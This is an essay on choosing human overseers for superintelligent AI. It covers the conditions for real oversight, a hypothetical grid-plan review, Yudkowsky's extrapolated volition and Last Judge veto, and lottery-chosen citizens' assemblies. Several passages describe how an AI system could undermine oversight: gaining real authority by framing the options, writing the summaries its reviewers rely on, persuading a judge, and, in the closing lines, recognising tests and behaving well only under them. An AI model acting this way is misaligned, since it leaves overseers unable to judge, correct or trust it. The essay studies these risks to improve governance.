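# Choosing human overseers for superintelligent AI, and whether their oversight can stay real

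## What it means to oversee a system that judges better than you

A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms the best humans at almost every intellectual task, including judging plans and arguments. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) took the arrival of such a system as a premise and declined to argue that it was likely. Some people who build AI now expect to see it. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, recalls spending a night in mid-2023 taking in the prospect of machines meaningfully smarter than people within his lifetime.

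Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people want it to, which leaves open whose goals those should be. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call a system directly aligned when its goals match those of its operator, and socially aligned when they match the broader goals of society, counting everyone the system affects. In one of their examples, a developer builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network. The model does this, and the developer carries on even though political polarisation rises steeply, so the model is directly aligned but not socially aligned.

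People oversee AI systems in case alignment has gone wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as one or more people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when its workings or outputs create a risk, and measures its effectiveness by whether harm becomes rarer or milder. An oversight body is a group of people with authority to set a system's goals, or to approve, change or stop what it does.

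This became a practical matter in 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes lab researchers who barely look at that code any more. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

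### Who sits on the body, and whether it decides anything

Even if a superintelligent system would obey whatever body people set over it, someone would still have to decide who sits on that body, because the body's decisions would bind everyone else. It would also be unclear whether the body's authority was real or only formal.

Choosing representative overseers and making their oversight real are separate problems, and solving one can easily leave the other unsolved. A lottery could seat a representative assembly that approves everything it is given. Three engineers at the company that built the system might have complete access and a working off switch, but no claim to speak for the people of a continent.

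The engineers lack legitimacy, which gives people reason to accept a body's decisions as rightfully made even when they disagree with them. Legitimacy can come from choosing members fairly or from good results. A body can have either without the other, as when a fairly elected council governs badly or a usurper governs well. A well-drafted constitution does not supply legitimacy either. In *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) grants that Anthropic has been open and thoughtful about the principles in the constitution it published for its Claude models, but denies that this amounts to democratic authorisation.

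*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that good results would not be enough, however capable the AI. Even if an AI could predict every consequence of its own deployment, an open society would still require that people be able to challenge important decisions through procedures they recognise. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, adds that a ruler can be credited with good results only if someone measures them independently. When a system's ability far exceeds that of the people judging it, the system may be the only party able to tell whether the chosen measures still track what people value.

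### Setting goals and reviewing cases

An oversight body could do two different jobs. One is goal-setting, which means deciding what the system should aim at and which limits it must respect. A city council does this when it asks for a bridge that will last a century and leave the old market standing. The other is case review, which means approving or refusing a particular plan or action that the system proposes, as an inspector does when going through the bridge's weld drawings.

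Case review depends on skill, and an AI system can be far more skilled than the people reviewing it. No grandmaster today could usefully veto a chess engine's moves. But the engine's owner still has the right to decide whether it plays to win or to teach a child, even if the owner is worse at chess. Rost takes the general point from the philosopher David Estlund, who gave the name "expert/boss fallacy" to the idea that knowing better what to do gives someone the right to be in charge. Rost also notes that people value governing themselves, which can be a reason to keep a decision local even where a higher authority would decide it better. Anyone who favours a handover, a deliberate transfer of final authority from people to AI systems, has to answer both points.

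People can't simply choose the ends and leave the means to the system. Korinek and Balwit break delegation into three steps: working out what one wants, conveying it, and having the agent turn it into action. They conclude that in practice nobody can cleanly separate them. A stated goal is a stand-in for the outcomes its author has in mind, and the author has imagined only some of the ways of meeting it, so someone can approve a goal without knowing what outcomes they have approved.

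Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, considers an extreme case in which ants have aligned humans with the ants' own wishes. In one version, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on vast farms and release them beside the colonies to spear them. The ants could not have ruled this out beforehand, because they have no concept of a farm, and no explanation afterwards would help. Another version permits the humans only actions that ants can recognise. When a fungus strikes, the humans steer sick ants away from the nest but may not use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse. In a later version, a human council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand, so the humans are in effect setting the goals.

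How much this matters depends on how far AI's judgment exceeds people's. Conitzer describes a milder future in which AI understands every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one of them after a lifetime of study. People could still contribute usefully, with a great deal of effort and help. Conitzer doubts that AI would stop improving there, and the doubt seems fair. Still, an oversight body makes sense only in something like this milder case, or for as long as it lasts.

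### Four conditions of real oversight

Several groups of researchers have tried to list what an overseer needs. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, say overseers need the power to affect the system, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Gaube and colleagues ask whether the relevant information is available, whether overseers notice it and interpret it correctly, whether they can act, and whether any action they could take would work. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, say reviewers need usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, the right to intervene, and a practical way to change the result. Without these, they write, approval becomes "largely formal".

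Put together, the lists come down to four conditions:

1. Information: the overseers can get at the evidence that bears on the decision, in a form they can use.
2. Competence and time: they are able to judge that evidence, and they have long enough to do it.
3. Independence: their judgement does not rest wholly on the system they are judging.
4. Power: if they say no, something different happens.

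The information overseers receive has to include the case against the AI's recommendation. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) counts an approval as substantive only if the person can inspect objections as well as evidence, ask for further checks, and actually override or escalate the recommendation.

Oversight fails most plainly when overseers spend too little time on each decision. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites documented cases from AI-assisted military targeting in which officers approved the system's outputs in as little as twenty seconds, mainly to confirm one demographic characteristic, without examining how the system had classified the target. Overseers can also lose competence, though this happens more slowly. Bodkin and colleagues point to randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning a new programming library, where AI help impaired their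 understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, without a significant gain in efficiency on average. People who rely on a system may in this way lose the skill they would need to check it.

The lists tend to leave independence implicit, though it is probably the hardest condition to maintain with a superintelligence. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) holds that effective assessment requires judgement at least partly independent of the system being assessed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly argues that putting a human "in the loop" solves nothing unless that human can see into the loop independently. A distinction drawn by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole in 1997 helps explain why independence matters. Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority goes to whoever controls the information and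 takes the initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI, arguing that a system that chooses the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers still formally approve the decisions.

On power, Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a procedure that ignores the human's input by default. But a human overseer does not have to handle every decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes a person whose contribution the process needs to produce any output from a person who stands outside the process and can correct it. The first may only be rubber-stamping, while the second can oversee a great deal and rarely intervene.

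In ordinary institutions, strength in one condition often makes up for weakness in another. A central bank can be opaque about its reasoning and still have to answer to legislators, who can replace its leadership. Rost argues that strength in one condition can't make up for weakness in another when the capability gap is radical, because transparency, answerability and the threat of sanctions all depend on the overseers' ability to evaluate the system for themselves, and all fail without it. The argument rests on political theory, not experiments, and is strongest where the system's reasoning is entirely beyond human understanding. Where the reasoning is merely hidden, Rost accepts that better tools for inspecting AI systems could restore some of the checks.

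### A 40,000-page plan

Suppose a system proposes a 40,000-page plan to rebuild a continent's power grid, and a panel of twelve people has 30 days to accept or refuse it.

A conscientious member who read all 40,000 pages at two minutes a page would need about 1,333 hours, or 167 eight-hour days. That is more than five times the time available.

So the panel divides the reading. Each member takes some 3,333 pages and finishes in about 111 hours, or 14 working days, which fits the time available. But two minutes per page is far too little to check the calculations, and most of the members are not power engineers, so the panel fails on competence. It also fails on information, though less obviously. Page 3,100 gives the settings at which the northern lines will disconnect automatically, and page 31,000 relies on different settings, but no member has read both pages. The twelve shares form 66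 pairs, and any pair could hide a conflict of this kind.

The panel asks for a summary instead. A hundred pages take a little over three hours to read, so time is no longer a problem. But if the system wrote the summary, the panel's review is not independent, even if the system is entirely honest. A system that judged some risk too small to change the plan will very likely judge it too small to mention in the summary, for the same reason. The panel could have a second AI system write the summary, but it would then need grounds for trusting that system and for thinking it could keep up with the first.

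On day 30, the panel is uneasy. It can legally refuse, but if the existing grid is close to collapse and the only alternative would come from the same system, refusing leads to either blackouts or another 40,000 pages. The panel would have more power if it could approve the work in one region and see how the new grid performs through a winter, with the option to stop there. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend roughly this kind of arrangement, with bounded permissions and human attention focused on the decisions with the greatest potential impact. They deny that people must review every action by hand. Approving the work in stages helps only with faults that show up early and that the panel can undo.

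The goal can also cause problems. Suppose the panel's original instruction was to provide reliable power at the lowest cost. Somewhere past page 20,000, the plan meets this goal by cutting off power to three thinly populated valleys on the coldest nights of the year. Nobody on the panel would have agreed to that, but they hadn't thought to forbid it. They would have had to know what was in the plan to write that limit into the goal.

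A good engineer might fully understand every page of this plan. But even a system that isn't superintelligent can overwhelm the panel by producing more than people can read. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI research output to threaten human oversight long before its difficulty does.

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let weaker judges supervise systems that outperform them, usually with help from other AI. In one such method, debate, a weaker judge decides between stronger systems. The term first meant making good use of limited human supervision, and later came to cover supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists scalable oversight as a research area and warns that its common approaches might not scale to superhuman systems. Bodkin and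 colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

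## One human veto at the end: Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal

A goal written in advance can miss what its writers never imagined, as the power-grid panel's did. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed leaving the goals unwritten and having a superintelligence work out what people would want. He worked at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), and his essay covers what a superintelligence should aim for, not how to build one. He also considered letting one person look at the predicted result and stop the system before it started.

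### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky distinguishes a person's decision from their volition. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, where he guesses it is, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is box A and his volition is box B, since that is what he would ask for if he knew the facts. Extrapolating someone's volition means predicting what they would choose if they were better placed to choose. Yudkowsky describes four ways in which they might be:

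- They knew more. Fred finds out which box holds the diamond.
- They thought faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better. Someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would see a much simpler way after another week's thought.
- They were more the people they wished they were. Fred wants to kill Steve because he hates him, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Killing Steve would not count as helping Fred.
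- They had grown up farther together. The system predicts how people would change by living and arguing with one another, because nobody forms their wishes alone.

The system also tracks how reliable these predictions are, using three measures called spread, muddle and distance. Spread is the uncertainty in a prediction, as when nobody can tell whether you will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you wouldn't want the banana if you had it but would complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to your present self. You would readily agree with a wish at a short distance, need long education and argument before agreeing with one at a medium distance, and find one at a long distance incomprehensible.

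Extrapolated wishes cohere when many people's wishes strongly agree, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might offset a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so coherence depends on more than how many people share a wish. Yudkowsky wanted agreement to be easier to block than to create. In one example, the system predicts with 80% probability that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. He thought this was a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have. If the predictions are too uncertain, the system leaves the question open and calls a programmer, or shuts itself down.

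The process might run only once, because the system would replace itself with a legislature or a constitution if people wanted that rather than a machine that goes on predicting their wishes. Within two days of writing the essay, Yudkowsky began to worry that rules demanding broad agreement would make a bad starting procedure too hard to replace. He removed them from the core of the proposal but left the original passage in the essay.

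### Counting everyone alive

Under this proposal, the system extrapolates the wishes of every living person rather than having a panel speak for humanity, and the programmers count for no more than anyone else. Yudkowsky defends this by asking what advice he would give al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and were sincerely afraid of getting it wrong. Neither he nor they would want the other to write in their own principles, but each could advise the other to distrust their present self and extrapolate from everyone. He also refuses to give wise and kind people more weight, because programmers who defined wisdom for this purpose would be "taking over the world by proxy".

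Under this proposal, the programmers still have to decide that everyone counts, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision. The details of the extrapolation can also matter a great deal. For example, a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult human, so a system that extrapolated each infant separately might turn the infant into something other than an adult human. Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolated wishes of the whole population to settle such cases, and to decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees.

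He defends the boundary at more length in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference page that Yudkowsky and others last edited in August 2023. He includes young children and uncontacted tribes because they will live in the resulting future, but excludes animals and the dead. He argues that if animals ought to have a say, people's extrapolated wishes will give them one, whereas including them by mistake could be permanent. But he admits that this argument would equally justify extrapolating only the people who built the system. His remaining reason is political. Living people can object to a project that ignores them, and "everyone alive" is a simple line that rivals might agree on.

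A reader's comment on the page disputes this. Some people would weight everyone by their present influence, and others would include everyone who has ever lived, or future generations. Equal shares would also take much of their current influence away from researchers, investors and regulators, which gives them a reason to resist. Under the proposal, future people depend on how much the living turn out to care about them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom warned that if the system acts only on broad agreement, an ungenerous bloc could prevent it from protecting those left out, such as animals or digital minds.

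People with cruel wishes count too. Yudkowsky hoped that most of them would drop those wishes once their wishes were extrapolated, but he accepted that 80% of humanity might remain selfish and outvote the rest. That majority might allow anyone with enough computing power to create innocent minds and torture them. He still refused to add a bill of rights, because he expected that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

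The Arbital page adds a safeguard. After extrapolating everyone, the system extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by contribution, and lets them accept or refuse the result. If they refuse, it extrapolates everyone again, but discards the parts of people that would disregard others if given unchecked power. The contributors vote once more, and a second refusal shuts the system down. This could stop a cruel majority, but it gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has.

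Even a tiny minority could be dangerous if the outcome is settled by bargaining on behalf of people's extrapolated wishes. In one version, a randomly chosen participant decides everything if no deal is reached. Suppose 1% of people want hell for everyone else, hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, and the other 99% would all choose heaven. Without a deal, the majority can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than getting nothing. The 1% can therefore demand all the resources in return for not creating hell. Thomas Cederborg pointed out this flaw, and Yudkowsky agreed in 2023 that it ruled out bargaining with random choice as the fallback.

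### When the wishes don't agree

Better-informed people might still disagree, but Yudkowsky argues that many disagreements rest on factual mistakes or on impulses people would rather not have. He also expects hatreds to cancel out across people, as when Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite outcomes, and goodwill to add up, as with Gandhi and Martin Luther King. Where disagreement remains, the system should not act. For instance, nearly everyone might agree that machines should not kill them, but people would still choose their own pizza toppings.

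That works well for pizza, but if people remain divided over whether farming animals is a crime, leaving the matter alone means the farming continues.

Yudkowsky concludes on the Arbital page that if the system finds no agreement on anything, the programmers probably defined extrapolation badly and should think again. They would then be choosing a definition partly by its results. He warns that after a dozen attempts, the definition that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden.

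This makes it harder to answer the objection that the procedure embeds its designers' choices. Yudkowsky's answer is that the first definition only has to be good enough, because the system can then work out a better one. He concedes that different starting definitions might lead to different endpoints, but accepts this if each is a good place to live. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* treats the problem as much more serious. It argues that there are many ways to turn a person into an "improved" version and no fact about which is correct, so even a very intelligent system would not notice that it had the wrong one. Designers might require the improved person to approve of the method that produced them, but this test favours minds that approve of the method simply because it produced them.

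### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky considers appointing a Last Judge in case the system works as designed and the result is still terrible. Before launch, someone "chosen for their tolerance and broad-mindedness" looks at the predicted outcome and can approve or reject it, but can't change it. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," Yudkowsky writes. Someone who can adjust the outcome can impose their own wishes on everyone, whereas a rejection, he says, leaves humanity no worse off than before.

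A judge who can veto outcomes repeatedly, until one they like turns up, is choosing among them. Choosing from three outcomes gives the judge log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future, and choosing from sixteen gives four bits. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts, and thought that a team needing more was incompetent.

Yudkowsky was uneasy about looking ahead at all, because he thought any good future would certainly contain something that horrifies people today. Most American abolitionists of 1800, he suggested, would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000, and might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. But a team that doesn't look ahead has to trust its design without checking where it leads.

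Yudkowsky left open whether a judge would prove necessary. His general rule was to trust nothing until it works better than you do, so before launch the AI would have to be better than its programmers at checking whether such an AI works sensibly. That makes the judge's role odd, because if the AI has met this standard, a human refusal looks more likely to be the mistake, and nobody should launch an AI that hasn't met it, even if the judge approves.

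Yudkowsky says little about who might hold the veto. The programmers could vote among themselves on whether to stop, or delegate the decision to a judge. Although the proposal was designed so that nobody had to be chosen to represent humanity, the second option would let the programmers appoint one person to accept or refuse the result on everyone's behalf.

### Bostrom's preview

Bostrom calls this family of proposals indirect normativity, because people specify how the superintelligence should find the right values and leave it to do so. He compares Yudkowsky's version with several others. An AI told to do whatever is morally right would not have to settle whose wishes count. But if morality requires the greatest possible balance of pleasure over suffering, the AI might convert the accessible universe into machinery for producing pleasure, and kill everyone in the process because human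 brains produce pleasure inefficiently. Another version follows humanity's extrapolated wishes within the limits of what morality permits, which doesn't help if morality permits only the best available action. Telling the AI to do whatever people would have most reason to ask for could lead to the same outcome.

With stakes this high, it makes sense to preview the outcome before launch. Bostrom suggests first building an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, and asking it what the main system would do. The oracle could show the reviewer pictures of the future, statistics on population and well-being, and biographies of randomly selected people. It could also bring up things the reviewer had not thought to ask about, which would have helped the power-grid panel.

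Previewing the outcome could also restart the quarrels the proposal is meant to prevent. A member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist might both accept humanity's extrapolated wishes as the standard, because each expects well-informed people to come to share their view. Once they see the outcome, at least one has a reason to fight it. Bostrom still thinks a preview is prudent on balance. Like Yudkowsky, he prefers a simple veto, which the reviewer could use only a few times before the whole project ended.

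### What the judge could catch

A judge could easily reject a dead planet, but subtler failures are harder to spot. If one life in a thousand in the predicted future is a life of torment, twenty random biographies will miss it 98% of the time. Bostrom's oracle could also report the lowest level of well-being, which would expose the problem, provided that it measures well-being as the judge would. The judge has more usable information than the grid panel had but is no more independent, because the oracle may have the same errors about people's values as the main system and so fail to report the problem.

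The judge decides using present values, not the ones they would hold if they knew more and had thought longer, so they may refuse a good future because it looks strange. They may also accept a bad one because the oracle presents it well, and experiments on how easily AI persuades people can help gauge that risk. Yudkowsky imagines a judge who sees infants growing into something other than humans, their parents weeping, and wise-sounding philosophical justifications. The judge must decide whether to trust the parents' grief or the philosophy, and can answer only yes or no.

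One remedy would be to extrapolate the judge as well. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* describes how this could fail even with a working switch. If the designers have misunderstood what a human mind is, the procedure might produce a mind that knows it isn't human, feels it has no right to veto something humans began, and lets a terrible plan through. If the judge and the plan rest on the same mistaken assumption, the judge may also be unable to see the mistake. These thought experiments don't show how likely such failures are, but the second worry applies to any reviewer produced by the method under review.

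The judge may also lack real power. Yudkowsky suggests on the Arbital page that the programmers should learn only that the answer was 0, so that they can't tinker after a refusal. This could perhaps be done by putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off on that answer. That would give the judge a strong personal reason to answer 1, and would prevent the programmers from correcting whatever the judge had found. A team whose judge kept refusing might also decide that the switch was faulty and disable it, especially if a rival was about to launch something worse. In that case, a refusal could leave humanity worse off.

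If the judge accepts, human oversight ends. Yudkowsky expected that the system would at some point run irrevocably and the programmers would have no further special role. He expected people's direct votes to carry more weight as people became wiser. Anyone who objected in the meantime might get no reply, because he thought a system that argued with people would stop them working out their own philosophies. The proposal includes one human review before the handover and gives people no procedure for challenging what the system does afterwards.

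Yudkowsky no longer thinks anyone should try extrapolated volition with a first superintelligence. On the Arbital page, he recommends starting with a system that performs a limited task, and leaving extrapolated volition as a later step that rivals could agree to in advance. In his 2023 note, he goes further, writing that anyone who could not reliably spot the flaw Cederborg found, "potentially including Eliezer", was not reliably smart enough to implement the proposal. He adds that it was probably a bad idea for people at present levels of intelligence to try, however long they deliberated. A Last Judge with an ordinary human mind would have to catch such flaws from a preview.

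## A global citizens' assembly chosen by lot

The programmers in Yudkowsky's proposal could have chosen the Last Judge themselves. A lottery would prevent them from choosing the overseer, and it could select hundreds of people instead of one. Sortition means choosing the members of a body by lottery, usually with adjustments so that the group resembles the population. Organisers use it to fill citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people spend several weekends hearing evidence on a political question, discussing it in small groups and voting on recommendations.

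In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) propose a global citizens' assembly, chosen by lot, to slow the development of the most powerful AI systems. Hélène Landemore is a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister. Their assembly would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

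### Why rivals might need a witness

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI models to improve more slowly and promised outside evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours and made the same promise. Landemore and Tang doubt that this agreement can stop the race. The American and Chinese governments each fear that restraint would give the other an advantage, and American companies cite China when they argue against binding rules.

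Landemore and Tang compare the situation to a stag hunt, a game named after a parable of Rousseau's. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. They would all rather have the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he doubts that the others will stay. In their analogy, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

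An example with invented numbers shows how much trust this takes. Suppose each of six companies would gain 4 from a shared slowdown, 3 from racing, and nothing from slowing down while someone else races. Each is 90% confident that any one of the others will slow down. The chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so slowing down is worth 0.59 × 4, or about 2.4. That is less than the 3 from racing, so every company races. If a trusted witness raised that confidence to 98%, the chance would be about 90% and slowing down would be worth 3.6, so every company would choose to slow down without being forced.

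This works only if a shared slowdown is worth more than a lead. If a company would gain 6 by racing while the others held back, it would race even if it fully trusted them to do so, and a witness would make no difference. That game is a prisoner's dilemma, and some of the players talk as if they are in one. President Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*).

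Landemore and Tang think assurance requires both verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Outside evaluators could do the verifying, but a rival has little reason to be reassured if the companies hire the evaluators and define the risk thresholds. An assembly could not inspect a data centre and would have to rely on the evaluators for facts, but it could set a threshold that none of the competitors had written.

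Landemore and Tang had argued for a global assembly before, with Andrew Sorota, in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). In August 2026, Landemore set out a fuller design in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. It begins with an online consultation run through the AI companies' own chatbots, which could produce a draft charter for AI within months. People would then debate the draft with one another online. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts. The United Nations would be the natural convener of the global assembly.

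Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, an October interview with Tang, that polls give only broad indications of how people would judge different proposals. Someone answering a poll has a minute to think about a question that an assembly member might study for weeks.

Such an assembly is still some way off. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) described a permanent global assembly that was then being set up, but its first subject was climate. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to bring citizen deliberation into international AI governance, was holding workshops in September 2026 to design a toolkit for local assemblies.

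### How a lottery fills the seats

Organisers begin by inviting thousands of people at random. In France they do this by telephone. In Germany they must first choose which municipalities to draw from, because municipalities hold the population registers. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) proposes ways to divide the invitation letters among municipalities and tests them on data from a national assembly on nutrition.

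Most people invited decline or never reply. Those who accept form a pool of volunteers in which graduates are usually overrepresented. Organisers correct for such imbalances with quotas, requiring, for example, that a panel of 40 include between 19 and 21 women. A computer program, the selection algorithm, then draws a panel that meets every quota.

Quotas make it impossible to give every volunteer the same chance of selection. If only a tenth of the volunteers lack a degree but half the seats must go to people without one, each non-graduate needs nine times a graduate's chance. Older algorithms picked members one at a time, based only on whether each choice seemed likely to break a quota later. They usually produced a panel that met the quotas, but they gave some volunteers almost no chance of a seat.

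*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) presents LEXIMIN, an algorithm that makes the smallest of the individuals' chances of being selected as large as possible, then does the same for the second smallest, and so on.

Take a panel of two that must have one woman and one man, and one person with a degree and one without. Ten people volunteer:

- six women with degrees
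- two men without degrees
- one woman without a degree, Ana
- one man with a degree, Ben

Any of the six women can serve with either of the two men without degrees, which makes 12 possible panels. Ana can serve only with Ben, which makes a thirteenth. If the organisers drew one of the 13 at random, Ana and Ben would each have a 1/13 chance of serving, or about 8%, while each of the two men without degrees would have a 6/13 chance, or about 46%.

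LEXIMIN makes the Ana-and-Ben panel more likely. Let p be the chance that the draw produces one of the other 12 panels. Each of the six women can have a chance of p/6, while Ana and Ben each have 1 − p. The smallest chance is as large as possible when these are equal, which happens at p = 6/7. Ana, Ben and the six women then each have a chance of 1/7 (about 14%), and the two men each have 3/7 (about 43%). The quotas rule out giving all ten an equal chance, which would be 20%.

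A real pool of volunteers allows too many possible panels to list, so LEXIMIN starts with a few, works out the fairest odds across them, and adds whichever new panel would improve fairness most. It stops when no new panel would help. Flanigan and colleagues tested it on ten real assemblies. The largest had 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, so an equal chance would have been 6.4%. Under the older method, the volunteers least likely to be chosen had at most a 0.03% chance, whereas LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 2.6%.

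LEXIMIN can be manipulated, which matters if powerful interests care who gets a seat. Volunteers report their own characteristics, and in a large enough pool, those who lie can make their selection almost certain. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) reports that the opposite rule, which makes the largest chance of selection as small as possible, often leaves many people with no chance at all. Later algorithms are designed to keep anyone's chance from being too low or too high.

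LEXIMIN can also use very few of the valid panels. For the ten volunteers above, it needs only seven of the 13: one man serves with three of the women, the other man with the other three, and Ana with Ben. Everyone has the right chance of being chosen, but half the women could never sit with the first man. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) instead proposes giving every valid panel the same chance. This is equivalent to drawing names from a hat and starting again until the quotas happen to be met, which is easy to explain to a sceptical public. The paper's program could do this for 78 of 86 real assemblies and, under certain assumptions, resists lying as well as any method can. Ana and Ben would each have only an 8% chance of being chosen again, as before LEXIMIN. A second version lets organisers fix each person's chance first and then randomise everything else.

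Organisers can also hold the final draw in public by publishing a numbered list of, say, 1,000 valid panels and using a lottery machine to pick one. For an assembly meant to reassure both the US and Chinese governments, I suspect a public draw would matter more than a final small gain in fairness.

Members who drop out can upset the balance again, and *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) proposes choosing the original panel so that it stays representative when some of them leave. Bias on traits the quotas omit is a harder problem. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) found that an older quota-based method was unfair to groups the quotas did not cover. An assembly on AI could match the world's population on age, sex and education and still be full of people who volunteered because they love or fear the technology.

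### A hundred people for the whole world

The 2021 Global Assembly on the climate and ecological crisis tried this worldwide, without a world population register. Its organisers picked 100 points on the globe by a lottery weighted towards densely populated places. Local organisations near each point recruited several candidates, often by approaching people in the street or at home. A second lottery chose 100 members to match the world's population by region, sex, age, education and attitude to climate change. The members met online for about 70 hours between October and December and produced a declaration. The organisers took an early version to the COP26 climate summit in Glasgow.

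In their 2023 evaluation of the assembly, Nicole Curato and colleagues found that translation quality was uneven and that interpreters lacked time to convey nuance, stories and context. The organisers' report acknowledged that using English as the common language gave English speakers easier access to information. Curato and colleagues also thought the question's framing might have steered members towards cutting emissions and away from adapting to a changed climate, which may have suited better-off people. The lottery had no bearing on any of this, because the organisers had written the question before the members arrived.

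The assembly had 100 seats for 7.9 billion people, so each member represented about 79 million. A country of Canada's size would have had no member in about 62% of random draws of this size. A random panel of 100 has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of including nobody from a 1% minority. For a panel of 1,000, the chance is about 0.004%.

A larger panel's opinions are also more likely to match the world's. If 55% of the world holds a view, it will be a minority view on about 16% of random panels of 101 people, but on fewer than 0.1% of panels of 1,001.

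But the people with most at stake may be a tiny group. Suppose the three valleys that lose power in the grid plan hold one in 10,000 of the continent's people. A panel of 1,000 would include nobody from them about 90% of the time. The assembly would then hear from them only if it could tell from the plan that they were affected and invited them to give evidence. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) puts forward five models, one of which would help somewhat by surrounding a global assembly chosen by lot with community assemblies that anyone can organise.

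### Lottery, election or appointment

Claudia Chwalisz founded DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies. She told Stefanotti, in *Citizens' Assemblies*, that members chosen by lot think differently because they cannot be re-elected. They have no campaign to pay for, so lobbyists lose one of their main ways to gain influence. The drawback is that voters can't remove a member who is lazy or has taken a bribe. Short terms limit the damage, but members then leave just as they begin to understand the subject.

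Elections would give members a clearer mandate, but a worldwide election would need the cooperation of governments that do not hold competitive elections at home. A lottery needs less cooperation, but a government that can intimidate volunteers or that controls the list of names can still shape the pool from which its country's members are drawn.

Appointing overseers is the obvious way to get expertise, but it lets whoever appoints them influence how strict they will be. Even so, an assembly drawn at random would be a poor replacement for a company's appointed board, because it would be bad at hiring executives, reading accounts and acting within days, all of which a board has to do.

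### When the majority is likely to be right

Fairness is one reason to accept an assembly's decisions. Some of its defenders also think it would decide well.

In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet proved what is now called the jury theorem. It applies when a group votes on a question with one right answer, each member has the same chance, above one half, of being right, and the members' errors are independent. The majority is then more likely to be right than any one member, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. With 101 members who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time, and with 1,001 members it is right more than 99.9% of the time.

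The same arithmetic makes larger groups less accurate when each member is more likely to be wrong than right. If each member is right 45% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right only about 16% of the time, and the majority in a group of 1,001 is almost never right. People can easily do worse than a coin toss on a technical question where the natural guess is wrong. For example, someone might reasonably assume that a model which behaves well in every test will behave well after release, but a more capable model may have recognised the tests.

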